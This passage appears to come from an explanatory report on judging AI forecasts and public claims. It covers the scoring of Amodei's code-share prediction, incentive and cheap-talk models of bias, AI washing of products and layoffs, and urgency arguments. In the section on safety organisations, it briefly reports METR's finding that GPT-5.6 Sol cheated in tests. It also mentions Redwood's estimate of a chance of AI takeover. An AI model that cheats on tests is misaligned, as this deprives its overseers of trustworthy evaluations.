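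The prediction failed if it is read as a claim about all code, though the evidence is rougher than critics suggested. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* checked it after six months and concluded that it was nowhere near coming true. But the article's company figures for AI-written code, about 30% at Microsoft from April 2025 and over 25% at Google from November 2024, were too old to show what had happened by September. The article also cited surveys in which programmers distrusted AI's code, but these concern the code's quality, not its quantity. When The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, it gave an F and estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code.

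Better figures published later support the same conclusion. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026) reports a study in the journal *Science*, which found that AI wrote about 29% of American functions in the programming language Python on the code-sharing site GitHub. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. EconoTimes adds that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but it would have to be more than double either figure to reach 90%.

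The result is closer to the forecast if "the code" means Anthropic's code. About seven months after the talk, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into the company's shared codebase. If the count included all useful code, such as scripts run once and thrown away, Redwood thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Some of its evidence came from private conversations with Anthropic employees, which outsiders can't check.

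Amodei defended the prediction in October 2025 while talking to Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. He said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, and Amodei replied "on many teams", though "not uniformly". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reported this as "most teams". Redwood believed that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. It objected less to the missed forecast than to Amodei's failure to correct the record, and it noted that he had an incentive to make AI progress look fast. Redwood takes AI seriously, and in the same post it estimated a chance of about 20% that misaligned AI systems take over the world within ten years.

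To score the prediction, someone has to supply the missing probability. Redwood suggested that "three to six months" implied a middle guess of four and a half months and about a 65% chance of success within six months. The table gives Brier scores for 65% and for a more confident 90%.

| Meaning of "the code" | AI's share, late 2025 | 90% by 10 September 2025? | Score if he was 65% sure | Score if he was 90% sure |
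|---|---|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Unmeasured, probably under half | No | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | No | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Nearer 90% than 50% | Unclear | 0.12 or 0.42 | 0.01 or 0.81 |
| Code merged by certain Anthropic teams | About 90% | Probably | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The same sentence can therefore score almost perfectly or very badly. On the logarithmic score, a 65% forecast of something that doesn't happen loses 1.5 bits. A 25% forecast would lose 0.4 bits, about 1.1 fewer than Amodei's. This fits Redwood's guess that its own expectations would have beaten his by a little over 1 bit.

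Anthropic's later figures show the share of code written by AI rising but don't settle the question. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming agent, Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of code across the company. Nolan's article reporting this also quotes a company spokesperson's figure of 70% to 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026 and explained that company leaders' higher estimates also counted scripts and experimental code.

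Anthropic then stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define "contribution" and that the figure comes from internal records no third party has verified.

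If a contribution means roughly the same as a merged line, Anthropic reached 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the talk rather than the predicted three to six. The date may be earlier, because Anthropic can't attribute every line that Claude writes. Redwood had expected 9 to 15 months, so it may have been too optimistic as well.

AI's share of new code at Google also rose, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, puts it at "well over 30 percent" in April 2025. By April 2026 it was 75%, and Singh, in *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*, quotes Google's chief executive describing that code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". Google was well short of 90%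 when Amodei's forecast window closed, and still short of it seven months later.

Amodei's forecast looks better when compared with a baseline. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, and someone who predicted no change would have been right that the share would stay below 90% in September. But if the share was about 50% by October, a prediction of 3% missed it by 47 points and Amodei's 90% missed it by 40. On that estimate, Amodei beat the baseline on the size of the share but not on whether it would reach 90%.

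Amodei could have avoided most of this by adding one sentence. For example, he could have given a 65% chance that Claude would write at least 90% of the lines of code merged into Anthropic's main codebase in the first ten days of September 2025, by the company's own count. Redwood asked for forecasts of this kind and worried that criticism like its own would discourage executives from making any.

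Even a precise criterion would not have settled what AI's share of code means for programmers. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's total output in 2024. Some of the remainder is also machine-generated, so engineers weren't necessarily typing more, but a high AI share doesn't show that people's work shrank in proportion, or how much faster they worked. Redwood guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Amodei estimated a roughly tenfold gain for his own teams.

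### What scoring cannot settle

Scores for long-range forecasts arrive too late to guide the decisions that governments and students have to make now. If one person gives AGI by 2050 a 10% chance and another gives it 60%, we may have to wait until 2050 to score them. Scores on short-term forecasts are a partial substitute, but someone who predicts next year's AI test results well may only be good at extending trends, and whether AGI arrives by 2050 may depend on whether those trends continue.

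A forecast of a one-off event can be scored, but a single score is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Suppose one forecaster says 80% and another says 60%, and the true probability is 80%. On average, the better forecaster gains 0.13 bits per question over the other. It takes about 33 independent questions like this to build up odds of 20 to 1 that the better forecaster's numbers are right. Questions about AI often aren't independent, since a single advance in programming agents would affect jobs, share prices and research at once.

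Some forecasts change what happens. Amodei made a prediction about code at the company he ran, and Redwood noted that staff might raise AI's share of that code by using Claude as much as possible in order to learn from it. Warnings can instead make the predicted event less likely. A researcher might give a 60% chance that AI agents will shut down a power grid within two years, after which the government pays for better defences and the grid stays up. The researcher's Brier score would be 0.36, worse than the 0.0025 of someone who said 5%, even if the warning was the reason the grid stayed up.

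A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition fails. Anthropic wrote that if the trend in task length holds, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. If the trend slows, that doesn't make the statement wrong. A forecaster can partly solve this problem by also giving the chance that the condition holds and the chance of the outcome if it doesn't. For example, suppose the trend has a 50% chance of holding, and the outcome has an 80% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Together these imply a 45% chance of the outcome, which anyone can score whether or not the trend holds. The 80% still goes untested if the trend breaks, so a speaker who always attaches conditions that rarely hold can go for years without a score.

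## Incentives and bias in public claims about AI

Many claims about AI will be impossible to check for years, so listeners judge them partly by who makes them. Amodei's company, for example, sells the programming agent whose progress he predicted. A financial interest like this can skew what the public hears even if nobody lies.

### Misreporting, self-persuasion and selection

The simplest case is deliberate misreporting, such as a founder telling investors that software does the work while knowing that hired staff do it. Outsiders can seldom prove this because the evidence is in private messages and internal records, which usually come out only when a regulator or a court demands them.

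People who have a reason to want a conclusion tend to find the arguments for it more convincing, and they do so sincerely. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested this at four international debating competitions, where debaters are randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they estimated how likely it was that factual statements helpful to one side were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, for instance, the statement concerned how many Britons saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. Debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win in the other rooms.

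In a study by Schwardmann and colleagues, 473 debaters tended to believe the facts that suited the side they had drawn, and to think that side had the stronger case. Each effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. The researchers paid debaters for accuracy, using a proper scoring rule based on the same squared error as the Brier score. Neither raising the prize from €5 to €50 nor an hour of hearing the other side removed the bias. More experienced debaters had less biased beliefs about the facts, but were no less likely to overrate their side's chances.

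These effects were about a fifth of the size found in laboratory studies, and a third measure, donations to charities linked to the motion, showed only weak signs of bias. The effect could be larger for an AI executive, who argues one side for years, but the experiment can't show that. Self-persuasion might help people argue, since debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side received higher marks from the judges.

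It also matters when people learn about an incentive. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) had advisers recommend one of two investments to a client for a commission that depended on the choice. Advisers who learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards. Similarly, an employee who owns shares in an AI company knows about that financial interest before evaluating new evidence about AI.

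Selection can skew opinion within a group without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 engineers expect AI to transform the economy within ten years and 800 don't. If 10% of the believers and 1% of the others take jobs at AI companies, the companies employ 20 believers and 8 doubters. A survey would find that 71% of their engineers expect a transformation, compared with 20% of the profession, even if everyone answered honestly. Readers would be misled if they treated this as 28 experts independently examining the question and mostly agreeing. The believers might still have joined because they understood the evidence sooner than other engineers.

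People's statements from before they took a job help to distinguish selection from self-persuasion. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds an alternative to large language models. He now gains if investors think language models are a dead end. But he described his alternative in a 2022 paper, so the company can't have caused the belief, though it gives him a reason not to abandon it.

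### Cheap talk

Listeners who know that a speaker is biased can still learn something from what the speaker says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much they can learn. In the model, a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" when the sender faces no greater penalty for a false one than for a true one.

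Suppose an AI company knows the share of office tasks, m, that its systems will be able to do in five years, while the public knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The public wants its estimate to equal m, but the company wants the estimate to be m + b, where b is the company's bias. If b is 0.1, the company wants people to think AI will be able to do 10 percentage points more of office tasks than it will.

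A company can't credibly announce exact numbers here. If the public believed them, a company that knew the share was 30% would announce 40%. The public would learn to subtract 10 points, the company would add another 10, and the numbers would soon be uninformative.

Vague words can work. Say the company has two, "modest" for any share below some cut-off c and "dramatic" for any share above it. On hearing "modest", the public's best estimate is the middle of the lower range, c/2. On hearing "dramatic", it is (1 + c)/2. A company whose true share is exactly c must have no preference between the two words, or companies just to one side of the cut-off would use the wrong one. The estimate it would like, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two estimates:

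c + b = ½ · [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

When a company wants the public's estimate to be 10 percentage points above the true share (b = 0.1), the cut-off between "modest" and "dramatic" is 30%. The public estimates 15% when it hears "modest" and 65% when it hears "dramatic". A company whose true share is 30% wants the public to estimate 40%, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it gains nothing by switching words. The two words are crude, but they cut the public's average squared error by 63% compared with hearing nothing.

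Dean's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2017) derive the general rule for a speaker biased in the opposite direction. Reversed to fit this example, the rule requires each range to be wider than the one below it by 4b, where b is the company's bias (0.01 for 1 point), and allows N distinct words only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The company can convey less as its bias grows. With a bias of 1 point it can use seven words, and with 10 points it can use two. At 25 points or more, its statements carry no information.

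The ranges also explain why an admission against the speaker's interest is more informative than a boast. In the example, "dramatic" covers 70% of the possible values and "modest" only 30%, so the public learns more when an AI company calls its own technology modest. When a speaker gains by playing AI down, the public learns more if that speaker concedes that AI is powerful.

The model also has an outcome in which the sender talks at random and the receiver ignores everything, and Dean notes that nothing in the model rules this out. If the public has stopped listening to AI companies, a company gains nothing by starting to speak honestly, since nobody adjusts their estimate. Yet Sobel and Crawford showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would do better on average if they could agree to use the most informative vocabulary available before the sender learned the facts. A company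 that wants people to believe its good news therefore has some reason to submit to outside tests.

Real claims about AI differ from the model in two main ways. First, the public doesn't know the size of the bias, and people disagree about its direction, since some think the companies exaggerate what their systems can do and others think they hide how dangerous the systems are. Second, some false statements carry penalties, especially in documents for investors, where they can lead to prosecution.

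### Rewards for a lone correct call

Speakers may also shape a forecast to stand out, whichever way the outcome would affect their business. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled professional economic forecasters whose employers pay them for accuracy and for publicity. Publicity goes to whoever turns out to be right, and those who gave the same number share it. In simplified form, a forecaster's expected pay is:

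v − s(μ − x)² + P · f(x)/n(x)

Here x is the forecast, μ is the average outcome that everyone expects, v is basic pay and s is the weight the employer puts on accuracy. P is the value of the publicity, f(x) is the probability of x and n(x) is the number of forecasters who predict it. The middle term pulls forecasts towards μ, and the last one pushes them towards numbers that few others have chosen.

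Suppose that 100 forecasters care only about publicity, a prize shared equally among those whose predictions are correct. They all give growth of 2% a 40% chance, 1% and 3% a 20% chance each, and 0% and 4% a 10% chance each. If they all predicted 2%, each would have a 40% chance of winning a hundredth of the prize, but anyone who switched to 4% would have a 10% chance of winning all of it. Forecasters keep switching until 40 predict 2%, 20 each predict 1% and 3%, and 10 each predict 0% and 4%. Each then has the same expected reward, a hundredth of the prize.

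Forecasters who all privately expect the same economic growth could still publish forecasts as far apart as 0% and 4%, and an outsider would think they disagreed. Some of the public disagreement about when AGI will arrive may also misrepresent private beliefs, though AI forecasters do disagree in detail about evidence and methods. A bold date from someone whose living depends on public attention is therefore weak evidence that the person's private estimate is equally bold.

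*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who also have private information. It compares a contest in which the most accurate forecaster takes the whole prize with a market in which forecasters want to seem well informed.

An honest forecaster averages the common expectation and their own evidence, weighting each by its reliability. If the common expectation is that AI will write 30% of a firm's code, one forecaster's evidence points to 70% and the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 50%. In the contest, moving slightly further from the crowd costs almost nothing in the chance of being right, because the forecaster's own probabilities are nearly flat around their best guess. But it reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize. Ottaviani and Sørensen calculated the weight that forecasters end up putting on their own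 evidence when there are very many of them:

C = (√(t² + 4vt) − t) / 2v

t is the reliability of the forecaster's own evidence, and v now stands for the reliability of the common expectation. When they are equal, the contest weight C is 0.62 instead of the honest 0.5, and the forecast becomes 55%. When the forecaster's evidence is only a quarter as reliable as the common expectation, the contest weight is 0.39 instead of the honest 0.2, and the forecast is 46% instead of 38%. The less reliable the forecaster's evidence, the more the contest weight exceeds the honest weight in proportion.

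Forecasters who mainly want a reputation for good information also have reasons to distort their forecasts. If listeners took forecasts at face value, a forecaster unsure of their own skill would shade the forecast towards what everyone already expected, because an estimate close to the outcome makes the forecaster look well informed. Listeners who understand this stop taking the number literally, and the forecasts become vaguer. Forecasters who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate instead, because skilled people's estimates stray further from the common view. An AI commentator's incentives could therefore produce either a vague promise or an extreme date, depending on what the audience rewards.

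### Evidence from economic forecasters

The newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* collects forecasts of American economic growth from banks, industrial companies, consultancies and other firms. Laster and colleagues analysed 1,197 of its year-ahead forecasts, made by 129 firms for 1976 to 1995. The researchers expected industrial companies to care most about accuracy, because they use forecasts for their own planning, and independent forecasters to care most about publicity, because they need clients to notice them. Independents' forecasts differed from the consensus (the average forecast) by 0.82 percentage points on average, compared with 0.37 points for industrial companies. The type of firm explained about 10% of the variation in the size of these differences.

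Forecasters did not become more accurate by departing from the consensus. The consensus beat 37 of the 38 firms with long enough records, and its typical error was 22% smaller than the average forecaster's. Four firms beat it in 1977–86 and ten in 1987–95, but none did so in both periods. The press still celebrated the most accurate forecaster each year, and reporters had good reason not to embarrass the least accurate, who might have stopped sending in forecasts. A magazine can make a similar mistake when it profiles someone who "predicted ChatGPT" without counting the people who made equally bold predictions and were wrong.

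Forecasts can also lean towards what the forecaster's employer wants. Laster and colleagues cite Takatoshi Ito's finding that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's firm. They found almost no such lean in the growth forecasts they studied, but most of the forecasters' firms would have gained from strong growth, so there were few firms with different interests to compare. AI forecasts are closer to Ito's case, since a chip maker and a fund betting against chip makers would benefit from opposite outcomes.

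Studies of stock analysts fit the publicity model. If forecasts are honest, nobody can predict the error from the forecast itself, because a forecaster who noticed such a pattern would correct it. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most studies find high forecasts tend to be too high, and that research on company earnings clearly indicates exaggeration rather than herding. Some economists question whether the pattern is statistically reliable, since one unexpected event can make many forecasters wrong together.

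Exaggerated claims about AI aren't necessarily strategic. In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2017), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues found that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own information, while the consensus forecast underreacts. They attributed this to how people form beliefs. An AI commentator who doubles a forecast after trying a new model may be exaggerating for an audience or may sincerely be too impressed. Either way, the average of many forecasts is usually a better guide than a single forecast that stands out.

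### Who gains from which claims

Most groups in the AI debate have something to gain in both directions, as the table shows.

| Group | Gains if people think AI is powerful or close | Gains if people think AI is weak, distant or harmless |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Investment, recruits, customers, rules that small rivals can't afford | Lighter regulation, less anger about jobs |
| Investors | Higher prices for the AI shares they own | Profit on bets against AI shares |
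| Vendors of AI products | Sales and start-up funding | Sales of competing products without AI |
| Consultants | Fees for advice on adopting AI | Fees for rescuing failed projects |
| Media and influencers | Readers for dramatic stories | Readers for stories of failure |
| Safety organisations | Donations and political attention | Better relations with companies that give them access |
| Governments | Promises of growth, reasons to spend on a race with rivals | Less pressure to regulate or support workers |
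| Sceptics | A bigger target for criticism | Readers, speaking invitations, money for other methods |

AI companies use claims about capability to raise money. Anthropic's figure for the share of its code written by Claude appeared in the filing for its stock-market listing, where it helps persuade investors that the product works. Companies' interests in regulation are less clear. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The investor Marc Andreessen argued the following month that some people who call for AI rules stand to profit from them, because rules protect established companies from competition. He has an interest too, since his firm invests in AI start-ups that a licensing system could slow down. OpenAI has also lobbied for lighter rules. In a document that *Time* published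 in June 2023, it had told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, a category that would have brought stricter duties.

Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 collapse of the American housing market, disclosed in November 2025 that his fund held options that would pay off if Nvidia's or Palantir's shares fell. Soon afterwards he argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years. He would gain if investors agreed, but whether he is right doesn't depend on his options, and anyone can check by comparing the companies' accounts with how long the chips stay in use.

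In June 2023 the consultancy McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, estimated that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. The word "could" makes the estimate hard to refute, as does the lack of a date by which the gain should appear. Governments also use conditional figures. When the British government launched its AI plan in January 2025, it said AI might be worth up to £47 billion a year to the country if "fully embraced", so anyone disputing the figure would have to argue about what fully embracing AI means.

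Journalists and influencers earn their living from attention. The headline that presented the Citrini scenario as a forecast of a 38% fall probably drew more readers than an accurate one would have. Some influencers also work in the industry they describe. One example is Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur whose warning that time was running out spread widely in February 2026.

Safety organisations depend on donors who worry about AI, and this can affect which dangers get attention. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had supported a programme that placed AI policy fellows in congressional offices. Critics complained that the foundation's network drew attention away from present harms and towards distant catastrophes. METR also has an incentive to play down dangers, because it needs AI companies to let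 it test unreleased models. Its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in tests is more credible because publishing it risked annoying OpenAI, which had granted METR access.

LeCun's case shows that a sceptic's financial interest can result from a belief. Others, such as Marcus, write newsletters and books for readers who expect criticism of AI, and a critic who said the technology worked would disappoint many of them. Someone with neither shares nor a newsletter may still be reluctant to admit a public mistake.

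### AI washing of products

AI washing means attributing a product feature or business decision to AI when AI had little to do with it. Regulators have pursued several sellers for this practice.

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers. The SEC found that Delphia had told clients it used their data and machine learning to choose investments, when it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

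Later that year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, acted against DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Unlike Delphia, it did use software to produce legal documents, so the FTC's case was based on the lack of evidence for its claims. Such claims are close to the definition of hype as a claim without the support of sound experiments.

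In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases without human help. The prosecutors alleged that the true rate of automation was effectively zero and that contract workers in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. If the allegations are true, this is a clear case of deliberate misreporting, since a founder could hardly overlook hundreds of workers through bias alone.

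Regulators can act only on claims about what a product does now or what its maker has tested. Nobody can prove in court that a sincere prediction for 2035 is false, so sellers who want to exaggerate safely have a reason to talk about the future.

Investors can reward a company for little more than announcing a move into AI. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) reports that shares in Allbirds, a maker of trainers, rose by about 600% after it announced plans to move from footwear to AI. Such an announcement may be sincere, but a rise that large gives other struggling companies a reason to make one.

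### AI washing of layoffs

A company that dismisses staff has to give a reason, and "AI makes us more efficient" sounds better to shareholders than "we hired too many people" or "customers are leaving". But mentioning AI can also anger staff and politicians, which gives companies an incentive to leave it out. Incentives can therefore bias the stated reason in either direction, as they can other public claims.

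The best-known count of employers' stated reasons for job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that sells services to employers making redundancies and gets wide press coverage from its monthly reports. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers blamed AI for 54,694 of 1,170,821 announced job cuts, or about 5%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Here's why it's so hard to find a job* (2025). In the same months of 2026, they blamed it for 142,393 of 692,510, or about 21%. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German stock-market site's article on the 2026 figures, notes that Challenger counts announced cuts, not actual dismissals.

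The share jumped partly because total cuts fell by 41%. The 2025 total had included 293,753 cuts linked to the American government's cost-cutting drive, which had nothing to do with AI. But the number of cuts blamed on AI also rose 2.6-fold.

The monthly figures vary widely. AI accounted for 26% of announced cuts in April 2026 and 40% in May. Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026) put the May number at 38,579, the highest since Challenger began tracking AI as a reason in 2023. Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026) put the year's total of AI-attributed cuts at 101,743 by the end of June. Subtracting that and November's 20,992 from the 11-month total leaves fewer than 20,000 for July to October combined, about half the May figure.

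AI systems didn't become less able to replace workers that summer, so changes in capability don't explain the swings. A few large employers can move a monthly total, and technology companies made a large share of the year's cuts. Fashion may also affect which reasons employers give. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said AI had "come back strongly" as a reason in November after three months of few mentions. Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71% e atingem maior nível* (2026) quotes him as saying that consumer-goods makers and insurers now cite AI as well as technology companies, and that they link it to long-term plans for how people will work.

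*US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (The Business Times, 2026) reported in November that economic conditions had overtaken AI as the most cited reason for job cuts in 2026. The ranking depends on how employers label overlapping causes. The ten most common reasons for the first half of 2026 add up to 97% of all announced cuts, so Challenger evidently counts each cut under one reason. An insurer that loses customers and buys AI software in the same year has to choose one of these as the reason for its cuts, and may choose the more flattering one.

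When a company cuts jobs "because of AI", it can also mean that it needs the money for AI. Some technology companies say they are shifting spending from staff to AI equipment. Andy Challenger said in a statement quoted by CBS News that the money for these jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work. Layoffs made to pay for chips are in one sense caused by AI, but they don't show that AI can do the work.

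Amazon's public statements about AI and its job cuts changed within months. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff he expected AI to shrink the company's office workforce over the next few years. In October Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts and, in the same message, described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now" and attributed them to the company's culture. Press coverage had by then linked the cuts to AI, and a count of AI-related job losses based on the announcement could differ from one based on Jassy's later remark.

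The payments company Klarna made a stronger claim. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring customer service staff again. The assistant was still handling many conversations, so the claim had some basis, but it evidently wasn't doing everything 700 people had done. Whether a company later rehires for the same jobs is better evidence of whether AI replaced its workers than the reason it gives when it dismisses them.

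Altman said in February 2026 that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and that AI was also displacing some workers. His company, OpenAI, benefits if employers think its products can replace staff, but suffers if the public blames AI for unemployment. Neither interest makes his statement wrong, and Amazon's changing reasons and the monthly swings are hard to explain without some relabelling. But nobody has measured how much of the 142,393 is relabelling.

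### How far to discount a claim

An incentive matters because it makes someone more likely to make a claim that is false. Bayes' rule turns this into a number. Suppose a listener gives a claim about AI a 20% chance of being true and then hears someone make it. The new probability is:

0.2 × T / (0.2 × T + 0.8 × F)

Here T is the chance that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, and F is the chance if it were false. To use invented numbers, T might be 90% for both a neutral expert and the head of a company that profits from the claim, while F might be 20% for the expert and 60% for the company head.

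| Speaker | Says it if true | Says it if false | Listener's belief after hearing it | Listener's belief if the speaker declines to say it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 90% | 20% | 53% | 3% |
| Company head who profits | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Promoter who ignores the facts | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

The company head's claim raises the listener's probability only from 20% to 27%, and the promoter's uninformative claim leaves it at 20%, but neither lowers it. People who reject a claim because the speaker profits from it are treating worthless testimony as evidence against the claim, and they can be wrong if the claim already had good support. Testimony lowers the probability only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false.

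The last column shows why declining to make a claim can affect a listener more than making it. If the company head declines to make a claim that would profit the company, the listener's estimate falls from 20% to 6%, a much larger shift than the rise from 20% to 27% when the company head makes the claim. Cheap talk has the same asymmetry.

The same reasoning applies to sceptics. Suppose a critic whose readers expect criticism would deny the claim 90% of the time if it were false and 60% of the time if it were true. The critic's denial would lower a listener's estimate of the claim's probability from 20% to about 14%. A neutral expert's denial would lower it further.

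Claims from several interested speakers can together be strong evidence, but only if the speakers judge independently. If five company heads like the one in the table each made the claim after examining separate evidence, the listener's belief should rise to 65%. If all five had read the same chart and had the same incentive, the last four statements would add almost nothing, and the listener's belief should stay close to 27%. Agreement among the leaders of AI companies is probably closer to the second case, because they face similar expectations from investors and see much of the same public data, though each also sees private test results that the others don't.

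It is hard to estimate how likely a speaker would be to make a claim about AI if it were false. A listener can base the estimate on how often the speaker has made similar claims that turned out false, and lower it if the speaker has also done something that would be against the interests of a person who didn't believe the claim. The estimate matters less when speakers publish evidence that others can check. If an AI company releases a test that outsiders can rerun, the outsiders don't have to trust the company's account of the result, although the company may have run ten other tests and released only the one that went well.

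## Urgency and the fear of being left behind

Much public talk about AI warns that there is no time to spare. Checking a speaker's evidence and past claims takes time. Such a warning may be right, and people who always wait for better evidence will sometimes act too late. But hurrying at every warning will waste money and may lead to decisions that are hard to undo.

### The urgency argument

People who call for quick action on AI rely on four premises, though they seldom state them all:

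1. A large change is coming.
2. The time left to prepare for it is short.
3. People who move early gain a lasting advantage.
4. The action on offer secures that advantage.

The claim that AI will bring large changes and the claim that people who prepare early will be better off need separate evidence, because a large change doesn't always reward the people who prepare first. Smartphones changed daily life within a few years, but someone who bought one in 2008 probably uses it no better today than someone who waited until 2013.

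Whether to act also depends on how much the action helps. It is worth taking if:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

Here p₀ is the chance of a loss if the listener does nothing, p₁ is the chance if the listener acts, L is the size of the loss and c is the cost of acting. Suppose a translator has a 60% chance of losing $100,000 in future earnings to AI, and a $2,000 course would cut that chance to 59%. The course saves $1,000 on average, so it isn't worth the price. If a better AI model then raises the two chances to 80% and 79%, the translator is more likely to lose the earnings, but the course still saves only $1,000 on average.

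Speakers usually have good evidence that AI is improving, since test scores and demonstrations are easy to find. Their other premises depend on how long a change takes to reach most workplaces, whether early users of past tools still earn more, and whether people who followed the advice did better than similar people who ignored it. A striking demonstration can make the whole argument feel proven, even though it provides no evidence on these questions.

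### Matt Shumer's "Something Big Is Happening"

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, published *Something Big Is Happening* (2026) on X. Fortune ran a shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). Advisor Perspectives' *AI Panic Ignores Important Evidence* (2026) reported that the X post had more than 80 million views about a week later. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and New York magazine's interview with Shumer, *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), called X's counts "not-always-reliable".

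Shumer opens with February 2020, when most people ignored a distant virus that would close their offices within weeks. He thinks AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. The comparison fairly illustrates that anything that keeps doubling looks small until shortly before it is large. But it does not show that the time to prepare is short, because a virus spreads without anyone's approval, whereas a company has to decide to use AI and then reorganise its work. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, notes that the bank Morgan Stanley took about two years to get an AI assistant from first pilot to full use among its financial advisers. The comparison also gives no date, so people can reuse it. August (2025), in *Something's Coming*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel making it around New Year 2025, 13 months before Shumer.

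Shumer's use of METR's time horizon is selective. According to SeanZoR's outline of *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), Shumer wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert nearly five hours, and that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, perhaps every four. He expected AI to work alone for days within a year, weeks within two and months within three. His arithmetic is roughly right, since doubling every seven months turns five hours into about two working days after one year, just over a week after two and about a month after three.

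He left out that the model succeeds at such tasks only half the time, that nearly all of them are software or similar technical work, and that the hours measure how long the tasks take a human. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* put the horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%. The gap equals 3.4 doublings, so on the same trends a model with 80% success would reach each of Shumer's milestones 14 to 24 months later. METR had been more cautious with its own data. In a passage reproduced by 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, it expected agents to complete a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks "in under a decade".

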